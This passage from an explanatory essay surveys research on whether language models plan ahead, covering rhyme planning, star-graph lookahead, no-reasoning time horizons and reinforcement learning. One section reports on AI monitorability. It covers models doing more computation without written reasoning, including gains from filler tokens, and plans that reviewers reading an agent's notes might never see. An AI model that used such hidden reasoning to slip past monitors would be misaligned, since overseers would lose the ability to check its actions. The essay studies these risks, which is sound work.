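Its method was closer to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Claude. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end, features that mark the last few words of a line became active and directed the model back to the end of the first line, where it retrieved the rhyming sound. After a first line ending in "vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 4-billion-parameter model also began with "A love that grows" but ended on "doubt",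 which doesn't rhyme. So "A love that grows" was apparently a stock opening and not a step towards "fruit".

To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. These models normally rhyme in about 60% of cases, so 40% is high enough to meet the first condition.

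The second condition largely fails. Changing the rhyme features altered the middle of the line, but Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the line written under the change and from the line written normally, then had the model complete each. If the altered line had been building towards the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more easily from it than from the normal line. With the new rhyme's features still strengthened, however, the model was about equally likely to reach it from either line. Without this intervention, it completed the altered line with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

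This result makes the Claude experiments harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues showed that changing the planned word changed the rest of the line, but they did not report this stricter test. Some of Claude's new lines, such as the one about the meadow, plainly lead up to their endings. Claude may be a better planner than the Qwen models, or its average line might also do poorly on the stricter test. Hanna and Ameisen studied only one family of models, and feature tools for large open models are scarce. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler ways to measure implicit planning in rhymes and question answering, which could make it easier to compare models.

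The larger Qwen models showed signs of short plans. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in the middle of ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase leading to the chosen word, and larger models did this more often. But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

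*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model writing a function to arrange digits into the largest possible number. A feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote "digits", the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model did not sort the list. Instead, it set a running maximum to zero, which began a different procedure. The model was looking only a few tokens ahead, but the word it anticipated determined the program's method.

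### How far ahead, and how many routes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how far a model's activity before it starts writing relates to what it writes later. They trained small models on separate tasks and compressed their activity into a limited set of codes. Then they measured the *mutual information* between the code for the whole prompt, *A*, and the code for the activity behind each later token, *B*:

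I(*A*; *B*) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*))]

The sum covers every pair of codes. It is zero when knowing one code doesn't help you guess the other, and it rises the more one code narrows down the other.

The answer depended on the task. In an artificial grammar, where the next token depends mostly on its neighbours, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, where the model read a shuffled list of links in a network and wrote a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal, the information stayed high for later stops. On routes with two intermediate stops, the prompt activity carried more information about the second stop than the first, as it might if the model worked backward from the goal.

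Each network had two correct routes and one decoy, and no two of them shared an intermediate stop. On the short problems that the model solved, its activity while reading the prompt carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy. On problems with longer routes, which it solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

These are correlations, so the counting objection applies here too. A model that counted in twos from a random starting number would show high mutual information between its first state and every later one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The objection is weaker for the unused route, because the model never writes that route and the information about it can't just be a forecast of the model's own output. But the model might have identified all the links that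 lead to the goal without comparing the two routes. To show that it considered both, researchers would have to change the model's internal activity for one route and see whether it switched to the other.

### Hard problems with no written reasoning

The models in these experiments are far smaller than the best current models, and outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of most leading models. But outsiders can test how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. The result is a time horizon like METR's, except that the model must answer immediately.

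In September 2026, researchers estimated this horizon for GPT-6 Astra from 31 problem sets with very short answers, after confirming that the model used no hidden reasoning. Astra scored so highly on many of the sets that the usual curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours with no upper limit. To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary problem sets that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour. They had estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at three minutes.

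The imaginary sets have a large effect on the estimate. Using three instead of ten would roughly double it, and nobody knows whether Astra would fail every two-hour problem. The researchers think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which would mean that progress had sped up considerably since their first measurements.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a similar jump in mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. No model the institute had previously tested could get beyond problems that would take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who did the work, write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that several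 properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

As with ordinary time horizons, minutes of human work are not a measure of planning, so the September results for individual sets of problems are more informative:

| Problems, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 15 minutes |
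| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 37 seconds |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 23 seconds |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 2.7 minutes |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% | 32 seconds |

Psychologists use the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving balls between pegs, to test planning in people. Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 on this puzzle and on chess, the two task sets that most clearly require look-ahead, but its time horizon on them is still under a minute. The 19-minute estimate therefore overstates how far it can plan before it writes. These horizons are rough, and the one for chess doubles when estimated by a different method.

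Another test suggests that models can use extra tokens for internal work. When the researchers added a count from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The count contains no information about the problem, so the gain presumably comes from computation the model does while reading the count. This weakens the argument that a model without written reasoning must do the same small amount of work on every problem, although the effect was much smaller or absent on most of the other problem sets.

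Such abilities also seem to grow with pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI, found that models that predict text better after pretraining alone also reason better without writing out their reasoning. The prediction view would lead us to expect this, though the finding is about reasoning in general, not planning specifically.

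### From one line to several days

A plan for a line of verse is weak evidence about a strategy lasting several days. The line is perhaps ten tokens long, and nothing happens between the line break and the rhyme to upset the plan. The plan has one goal, and reaching it takes little more than a suitable phrase. The agents that played Civilization had to balance competing sub-goals and respond to rivals, and none of the experiments on internal features tested either ability.

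A long task also makes a latent plan hard to keep. The plan consists of activity at particular tokens, and the model can draw on it only while those tokens remain in its input. When a scaffold replaces old text with a summary, the model has to recompute its activity from the summary. Any part of the plan that the summary leaves out is lost unless the model arrives at it again. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its notes, which shows how much such losses can hurt performance.

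But an agent may not need to keep the plan. A dispatcher who forgot the delivery plan every night could still send the truck the right way each morning by working out the route again from the same map and order. An agent that can plan for a minute before each action could also behave consistently for days without storing a long plan. This would work best when the goal and current state are enough to determine the next step, and badly when the step depends on something the agent learned earlier and didn't write down.

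Developers typically use one model to review another model's actions and the reasoning text behind them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If an agent's strategy depends on notes, the reviewer can read them, but a short plan made afresh at each step may appear only in the agent's actions. Researchers could test which kind of plan an agent relies on by changing its internal activity early in a long task, leaving its notes alone, and checking whether its actions differ several days later. Hanna and Ameisen think their methods could extend from single words to larger choices, such as a model's decision to make a particular suggestion, but they note that there has been little work on this.

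## Can learning to predict text teach a model to look ahead?

Pretraining scores a model only on predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why it would teach a model to prepare for a much later one, as a model does when it settles on a rhyme at the line break. In theory, a perfect next-token predictor has to take the whole future of a text into account. It is less clear whether real training produces anything like that predictor, and most of the evidence comes from one small route-finding puzzle.

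### What a perfect predictor would have to know

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary language models with energy-based models, which give each complete text a single score and convert the scores into probabilities. Because the score covers the whole text, a plan that starts well but ends badly can get a low score. However, the conversion requires summing over all possible texts, which is infeasible in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. An ordinary language model avoids this sum by giving probabilities only to the next token. The paper proves that every model of one type still has a counterpart of the other type that gives each text the same probability.

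To get from next-token probabilities to the probability of a whole text, one multiplies them together. In the other direction, the probability of a next token is

P(next | text so far) = P(texts that begin with the text so far, then next) / P(texts that begin with the text so far)

Both terms on the right are totals over complete texts. Even the first token's correct probability therefore depends on everything that could follow it.

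The result can also take a form much like the planner's rule for choosing an action. If *s* is the text so far and *y* is a candidate for the next token, the ideal score for *y* is

*q*(*s*, *y*) = *r*(*s*, *y*) + *V*(*s*′)

where *r* is what *y* contributes by itself, *s*′ is the text with *y* added, and *V* combines the values of all possible continuations, with good ones counting much more than bad ones. Suppose that in the parcel example, keeping the truck in Leeds has an *r* of 1 and driving to York has an *r* of 0. On *r* alone, the drive gets a probability of 27%. If a single continuation follows each choice, worth −3 for staying and 2 for driving, the full scores are −2 and 2, and the drive gets 98%.

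The proof describes the best possible predictor, but it doesn't show that training can find it. It assumes a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a real model has to estimate *V*, a summary of every possible future, from the earlier text alone. They trained tiny models of both types, and both reached the same minimum error, but the texts were so short that a computer could add up all the possibilities.

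### A puzzle with one hard choice

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept that a perfect predictor could plan, but doubt that training will always produce one. They argue that on some tasks the model never learns to predict well. This objection is separate from the familiar one that small errors compound over a long text, which assumes that the model has learned to predict well.

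They demonstrate this with a *star graph*, in which several branches of equal length lead out from one starting point. Here is one with three branches:

```
4 → 9 → 2 → 7
4 → 6 → 1 → 8
4 → 3 → 5 → 10
```

The model receives the nine links in random order, without this layout, followed by the start (4) and the goal (8). It has to write the route 4, 6, 1, 8. The easy way to solve the puzzle is to work backward from the goal, because only 1 leads to 8, only 6 leads to 1, and 6 is next to the start.

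In training, however, the model is given all the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token of the answer, a practice called *teacher forcing*. When it predicts the 1, it already has the 6, so it only has to find the link that starts at 6. It can predict the 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Only the choice of 6 requires look-ahead. A model that guesses the branch and uses the shortcut for the rest gets 78% of the tokens after the start right, but only a third of the routes.

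Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can learn nothing more from the later tokens and has to learn the hard choice from that choice alone. To get from the goal to the 6, it must chain several look-ups together, and if any of them is wrong, it does no better than guessing. With ten possible operations for each of five look-ups, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and getting four of the five right would not improve the model's predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under assumptions of this kind, that the time needed to learn the choice grows exponentially with the number of look-ups.

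The researchers trained several models on 200,000 puzzles, including a version of GPT-2 that had already been pretrained on ordinary text. All of the models fitted the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles they did no better than choosing a branch at random. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models almost always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

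Two changes helped. The first was to have the models write the route backward from the goal, which made every step a simple look-up. Even models trained from scratch then solved the puzzle. The second was to hide the earlier answer tokens during training, so that the models had to work out the whole route from the links. This worked only on some of the easier graphs, but on those the models learned the last steps first, as they would if they were working backward.

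*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success with a related method, in which a model learns to predict several future tokens at once. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several such methods made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects richer tasks. A novelist, for example, may need to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory will resolve. A model that is given the conflict and backstory while learning to predict the resolution may never learn how the three depend on one another. They did not test this, and the couplet experiments give some reason to doubt that it holds in general, since Claude had evidently learned somehow to choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

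### Easy cases as stepping stones

Blondel and colleagues reply that the limitation comes from the difficulty of learning the best predictor, not from the goal of predicting the next token. If so, better training examples should fix it without a change to the training method.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found that ordinary training failed even on star graphs with nine points, but could succeed when the training puzzles had branches of different lengths, or when the goal could be any point on a branch instead of always the last. Models could still use the copying shortcut in these versions, so the shortcut cannot be the whole problem. The new versions included easier puzzles that were part of the hard one. A goal one link from the start needs almost no look-ahead, and a model that can handle it has less to learn when the goal is two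 links away.

The models did worse as branches became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund also argues that the star graph is a poor test of planning. In one experiment, models had to write down the first and last points of each branch. They could name the first point of a branch but not connect it to its end, even though following a branch involves no choice. They lacked the ability to follow a chain of links without writing it down. Planning requires that ability too, but a model without it may still be able to weigh options when the chains are short or written out.

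In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to look much further ahead. Their puzzles used more varied graphs with up to 41 points, and the network had to name only the next point on the route. When the researchers generated graphs at random, most required one or two steps of look-ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on deeper ones. They then generated equal numbers of puzzles at every depth up to 20. A six-layer network trained on hundreds of millions of these was almost perfect at every depth. Another network, trained on depths up to 12, could also solve puzzles at depths 13 and 14, but no deeper.

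Saparov and colleagues worked out how the networks did this. For each point on the graph, the network keeps a set of the points it can reach. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so if 6 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 8, the network learns that 6 leads to 8. The sets can double in size at every layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a similar result for networks with *k* layers, where *k* is at least three. Such a network can look ahead

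1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps

which is 33 steps for eight layers and 129 for ten. They also prove that a two-layer network can learn to search graphs it has never seen, given carefully chosen examples. But that network writes down each step of its search and backtracks when a branch fails. The proof about learning therefore doesn't cover the deep look-ahead that a larger network could do internally.

Even with the mixture of easy and hard puzzles, fewer training runs succeeded as Saparov and colleagues made the graphs larger, and larger networks were no more reliable. Letting the network write out its search made the task easier to learn, but the network still struggled on larger graphs.

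Ordinary text probably resembles the random graphs more than the balanced ones, since local cues are enough to predict most of it. Pretraining text contains easy and hard cases of many tasks, which should help, but nobody has arranged them so that each depth is equally common.

### Discovering a method and carrying it out

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each model on star graphs of a single depth and asked only for the first step. The model never sees part of the answer, so it has nothing to copy, but it also has no easier puzzles to learn from. By their count, the three-branch example above is a three-step puzzle, because a model working backward from the goal has three links to trace.

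They trained a small network from scratch and fine-tuned several large models, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. They counted a depth as reached if a model beat guessing by a margin that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests:

| Model | How it learned the puzzle | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
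| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, hidden reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small network reached a depth of three steps, which contradicts the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. GPT-4o, though enormously larger, reached only two steps further. Models also make mistakes at depths they can reach. On six-step puzzles, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 83% of the time with two branches and 42% of the time with ten, where guessing would give 50% and 10%.

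The small network had eight layers, which can be enough to look 33 steps ahead according to Ma and Sojoudi's result. Giving it up to 32 layers did not help. The network first learned to name any point next to the start, which amounts to guessing the branch. It then jumped quite suddenly to near-perfect scores on three-step puzzles, but on four-step puzzles it memorised its training examples and never improved on new ones.

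Xu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between discovering a method and carrying it out. Large models fine-tuned on six-, seven- or eight-step puzzles never did better than guessing, yet models fine-tuned only on five-step puzzles could solve some puzzles at each of those depths. So the models were capable of a longer search, but they couldn't discover the method when every training puzzle required one.

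The earlier illustration shows why this might happen. With ten possible operations per look-up, a model must search 100,000 combinations for five-step puzzles and 100 million for eight-step ones. A model that has already learned the method only needs to repeat it a few more times to solve the longer puzzles. If a model can use easier puzzles to learn one look-up at a time, it has ten options to try at each stage, or 50 in all for five steps. This also reconciles the low ceiling with the much deeper look-ahead that Saparov and colleagues obtained from small networks.

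The models' ability to execute a strategy is also limited. When the fine-tuned models failed at greater depths, they often named a later point on the correct branch instead of the first one, as if they had worked backward from the goal and stopped too soon. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of errors were of this kind.

When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write the route backward before answering, the models solved twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. Writing the steps lets the model store each result on the page and lets training correct each step separately. Another experiment suggests that the corrections matter a good deal. The researchers taught the small network to write its steps, then gradually removed them until it had to answer without writing any. It could then solve six-step puzzles with two branches, twice the depth it had learned to solve by itself.

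The ceiling may be less firm than the name suggests. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples per type of puzzle and acknowledge that more data might raise the model's limit. The results are also erratic. At five steps, GPT-4o was nearly perfect with two, three, five or ten branches but no better than guessing with four. Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five branches but failed with two and three. A fixed limit on what the models could compute would be unlikely to produce that pattern. It seems more likely that training sometimes finds the right method by luck, so repeating it several times might raise the ceiling a little.

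### When the model already knows the map

All these puzzles put a new map in the prompt, whereas a model that plans a delivery from York to Leeds has already read about both cities and the road between them during training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference matters by having a network memorise one very large star graph. Some training examples gave single links, and others gave full routes to some of the end points. The network then had to produce routes to the remaining end points, having never seen those routes in full.

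The network succeeded with ordinary next-token training, even on huge graphs, although Nagarajan and another researcher had introduced the puzzle to show how such training fails. While memorising the links, the network had arranged its internal representations of the points so that those joined by short routes were close together, including pairs that had never appeared together in training. It could then find the first step towards a distant goal roughly by heading in the right direction. This resembles the internal map that Bohnet and colleagues suggested as one explanation of how models find short plans.

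A language model might therefore look further ahead on a familiar road network than on an invented one, as the retrieval view also predicts. But the neural network in this study had to produce new routes, so it was not recalling a plan. It had combined separate facts into a form more useful for planning than a list. Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that the evidence for this so far comes from symbolic tasks and that results in natural language have been mixed.

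### False first steps

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, start from the equivalence that Blondel and colleagues proved and ask why models that should plan whole sequences often seem short-sighted. They suggest that the prompt is partly to blame. People write prompts, and human writing differs slightly from the text that a model itself would produce. The model is therefore less sure what the prompt calls for and leans more on its general expectations:

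P(response | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | response) × P(response)

The last factor is the model's expectations before it processes the prompt. When the prompt is hard to interpret, these expectations have more influence, and the response may start badly. As the model adds its own words, the text becomes more familiar to it, and its plan should become more stable and improve.

Yan and colleagues tested this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They showed each model 64 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and asked it to continue the list. Llama's first number tended to be too low. When the true average was 10, its first number averaged −1.9, though later numbers came close to the right level. When the researchers gave Llama a list it had generated itself, its first number averaged 9.4.

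The other results are less consistent. When the true average was −30, Llama's first number was further off after its own list than after the random one. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two kinds of list was statistically significant.

In another experiment, the models wrote long lists of guesses at people's heights. As a list grew, the model's internal activity became a better predictor of its next few guesses, which Yan and colleagues interpret as stronger planning. But the models always chose the most likely token, which can make a list become repetitive, and a repetitive list becomes easier to predict whether or not the model plans it. Hanna and Ameisen's counting objection therefore applies here too.

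A poor first number in a list also doesn't prevent a good second one, whereas a wrong first step on a star graph leads away from the goal, and the model has to notice the mistake and turn back. Yan and colleagues question whether their findings extend to free text. A simpler explanation for many false first steps may be that the model never learned to look far enough ahead, however familiar the prompt. The equivalence holds for a perfect predictor, and the star-graph experiments show how far real models can be from one. Giving models the same star graph, described once in their own words and once in a person's, would help to show which explanation is right.

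### How much prediction explains

Next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, contrary to the strong objection to the prediction view. Small networks trained only to predict the next step have learned to look up to 20 steps ahead. Language models' internal plans for upcoming words, which grow with model size, are a natural example of the same ability on a smaller scale. But the strong form of the prediction view is also wrong. A perfect predictor would look ahead as far as the text required, but training reliably produces this ability only when easier cases lead up to the hard ones or when the model has already learned the map.

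Learning to predict text may help with long plans more indirectly than directly. Textbooks, worked solutions and manuals contain intermediate steps, and a model that learns to predict them learns to write such steps itself. Each step then requires only a little look-ahead. In the star-graph experiments, writing out intermediate steps extended planning from five steps to twenty. Learning from such texts would also explain why step-by-step prompts helped even before reasoning models existed.

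The ceiling of five to seven steps does not establish a limit on the real plans a model can make without writing out the steps. Xu and colleagues chose star graphs because they contain no clues, so a model has to trace the whole branch to do better than guessing. Real problems contain many clues. For example, a driver leaving York for Leeds can rule out the road to Scarborough without tracing it to the end.

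Xu and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.4, so we don't yet know whether later models have passed seven steps. GPT-6 Astra quite likely could, since it made large gains over GPT-5.5 on chess and the Tower of London without written reasoning. But those puzzles offer clues about which moves are good, and some of the gain could come from recognising such moves. Testing Astra on star graphs of eight, ten and twenty steps, with its reasoning turned off, would be inexpensive and would answer the question directly.

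A high score from a finished model such as GPT-5.4 or Astra would not settle what prediction alone can do, because these models have had a great deal of training after pretraining. The Qwen results are clearer evidence, because Xu and colleagues started from versions that had only been pretrained and then trained them on the puzzles with next-token prediction. The best of those versions reached five steps.

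## What reinforcement learning adds

The pretrained Qwen models reached a depth of five steps on star graphs by learning to predict the next token. The models that finish week-long software tasks were also trained with reinforcement learning, often with a score that depends only on whether the final result is right. It isn't obvious how training on such a score could teach a model to choose a good sub-goal thousands of tokens earlier.

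### How one score reaches every step

A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another. Zhao, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, set out the procedure. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's *advantage* is

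*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in an answer with a negative one.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the parcel problem and two succeed. Every token in the successful attempts gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the failed attempts gets −0.58. If one of the successful plans included an unnecessary drive to Hull, training reinforces that drive as well.

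Useful steps stand out only over many attempts. Suppose half of the attempts begin by noting where the truck is, and 40% of these succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. Attempts with the note then have an average advantage of 0.35, and attempts without it have −0.35. Training therefore makes the note more common, even though the scoring program checks only whether the parcel reached Leeds. The drive to Hull appears in failures at least as often as in successes, so training gradually removes it.

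The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection AI, gives a formula for this. If a behaviour occurs in a share π of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage *Ā*, one batch of training adds

Δθ = κη · π · *Ā*

to the behaviour's weight on a logarithmic scale, where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With equal advantages, a behaviour found in one attempt in a thousand gets a push 500 times weaker than one found in half of them. Beam's developers found that the behaviours present before reinforcement learning helped to predict those present afterwards, but that some became much more or less common. Their predictions improved when they also took account of how much each behaviour raised the reward. They were studying behaviours relevant to safety, but the same reasoning should apply to a habit of planning.

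When every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

### Is planning "not explicitly trained for"?

Training can target planning even though nobody in this process labels the planning steps. Suppose a developer rewards deliveries only in problems where the truck starts in the wrong city. No attempt can succeed without a detour, so rewarding delivery in effect rewards planning the detour. It would therefore be misleading to call the resulting planning emergent if that means training did not target it, even though the developer never wrote "plan" into the scoring program.

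The developer doesn't choose the model's particular method. The model might work backward from the goal, try out routes in writing, or learn a rule that happens to cover all the training problems. The method can therefore reasonably be called emergent, even if the ability can't.

The clearest case of emergent planning would be a planning ability that appears on tasks unlike any the model was rewarded for. For example, a model rewarded only for algebra might become better at planning deliveries. Showing this requires knowing which tasks the developer rewarded, and outsiders don't have that information for most leading models.

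### Counting strategic phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to observe planning as it developed. They divided the tokens in models' solutions to mathematics problems into planning tokens, such as those in "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which make up the algebra and arithmetic. Rather than choose planning phrases by hand, they extracted three- to five-word phrases from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, since a strategic phrase should be useful in many problems.

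Wang and colleagues followed eight models, some of which also handled images, and found two overlapping phases. At first the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens. Later the variety of strategic phrases increased, along with accuracy and solution length. They conclude that models first learn to carry out steps reliably and then improve mainly by exploring strategies.

Not every model followed this pattern. Stronger models, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had little or no first phase. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B never reached the second phase, and its performance stalled and then declined. A Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek's worked reasoning explored strategies from the start. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that worked examples of good reasoning habits let Llama catch up with Qwen.

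The measure itself is weak, however, because it counts phrases and not plans. The published list of strategic phrases includes "but", "so", "now" and "okay", which appear in almost any explanation. Wang and colleagues measure variety by the entropy of the phrases' frequencies,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is each phrase's share of the total. A model that only ever used one phrase would score zero. If it came to use "now", "recall that", "to verify" and "alternatively" equally often, it would score two bits (with logarithms to base 2), even if it solved every problem in exactly the same way as before. Wang and colleagues did check that removing a random 30% of the phrases left the curve almost unchanged. That shows that the result doesn't depend on a few phrases, but a list made up entirely of filler words could pass the same test.

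Their study of errors is better evidence because it concerns what went wrong in a solution, not how the solution was worded. They had GPT-4o sort the models' failed solutions by cause, and errors of planning and strategy fell more than other errors. On Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors did not fall at all. This measure depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and planning errors had further to fall if they were more common to begin with.

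### Paying extra for planning

If planning is what holds models back, rewarding it more should help. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the advantage of each planning token from *A* to

*A* + 0.2 × |*A*|

which makes the reward in a successful attempt 20% larger and the penalty in a failed one 20% smaller. With this change, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 68.5% to 73.1%. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the gain over ordinary training was about two points for this model and four for Qwen3-4B-Base. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was only half a point, and the model did worse on two of the six.

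Zhao and colleagues ran the same method on different training problems and found smaller gains, 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.4 for Llama. They were promoting a competing method, but they also objected that strategic phrases can accompany bad reasoning as well as good. They found that many of the words that mark uncertain points in a solution were about equally common in right and wrong answers.

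Under this formula, the bonus can make even a useless phrase more common. Suppose such a phrase appears once in each of eight attempts, two of which succeed. In the version of the advantage that Wang and colleagues use, which leaves out the division by σ, successes get 0.75 and failures get −0.25. These sum to zero over the eight attempts, so ordinary training would not make the phrase more or less common. With the bonus, the values become 0.9 and −0.2, which sum to 0.6, so the phrase becomes more common. Some of the extra variety of phrases that Wang and colleagues observed under their method may therefore come from the bonus itself. This effect doesn't explain the higher scores as easily. Giving the same bonus to equally common phrases with no strategic meaning would show how much the choice of phrases matters.

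Zhao and colleagues instead give a phrase extra credit only if it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones and the model was uncertain at that point. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average by four points over ordinary training. The result suggests that focusing on the decisive parts of a solution helps, but that a fixed list of phrases is a crude way to find them.

### Does training uncover old abilities or build new ones?

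In 2025 Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the pretrained model could already do. They compared models using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models matched or overtook them when both were given many attempts.

Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 5% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Its pass@*k* is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for one attempt and 96% for 64. Suppose also that the trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@*k* is 70% for any number of attempts. The original model overtakes it at 24 attempts. Training has made the model far more useful, since few people want to read 24 answers, but it has not enlarged the set of problems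 it can solve.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two replies in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues found both effects, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

Shen and colleagues investigated the dispute by training their own models on chess, where they could control all the training data and check each move. The models had between five million and one billion parameters. They first learned to predict moves in human games, then learned from examples to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they solved chess puzzles and received a reward only if every move in the solution was correct.

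If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's existing preferences, the new probability of each move would be roughly the old one raised to some power and rescaled:

P(move after) ∝ P(move before)^α, with α greater than 1

Sharpening can't change the order of the moves. If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and α is 2, they end up at about 73%, 26% and 0.3%. If the 4% move was the right one, the model has become less likely to choose it. Shen and colleagues found that the sharpening formula fitted only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model had favoured. This helps explain why the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt rose considerably while the share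 solved within 16 attempts barely changed for the larger models.

The rescued moves are weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues' claim than they may seem. A model that gives a move a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 tries, so the original model could already find the move. But if a solution needs five such moves in a row, the model would find it by chance about once in ten million attempts. Training that makes each move likely therefore produces a sequence that the original model would almost never have written, even though it could already produce each step. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but a planner is useful because of the sequences it can produce.

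In this experiment, reinforcement learning made the chess models better at proposing and choosing moves without making them look further ahead. After training, they considered more alternatives and better ones, but the longest line they examined stayed about the same length, and they still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves.

Pretraining also strongly affected how well reinforcement learning worked. The better a model predicted human games, the higher it scored after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. These results favour the mild form of the reward view, in which a model learns the fragments through prediction and learns to use them through rewards.

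*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) offers indirect evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model in a fairly simple way. Across eight models and seven training methods, a single dominant direction in the change to the model's weights accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. For a layer whose weights form a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a change of this kind takes only 8,192 numbers to describe, although the table has nearly 17 million entries. A change this simple probably couldn't store a large body of new knowledge, but it could still alter how a model uses the knowledge it has.

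### Alchemy, livestock and electronics

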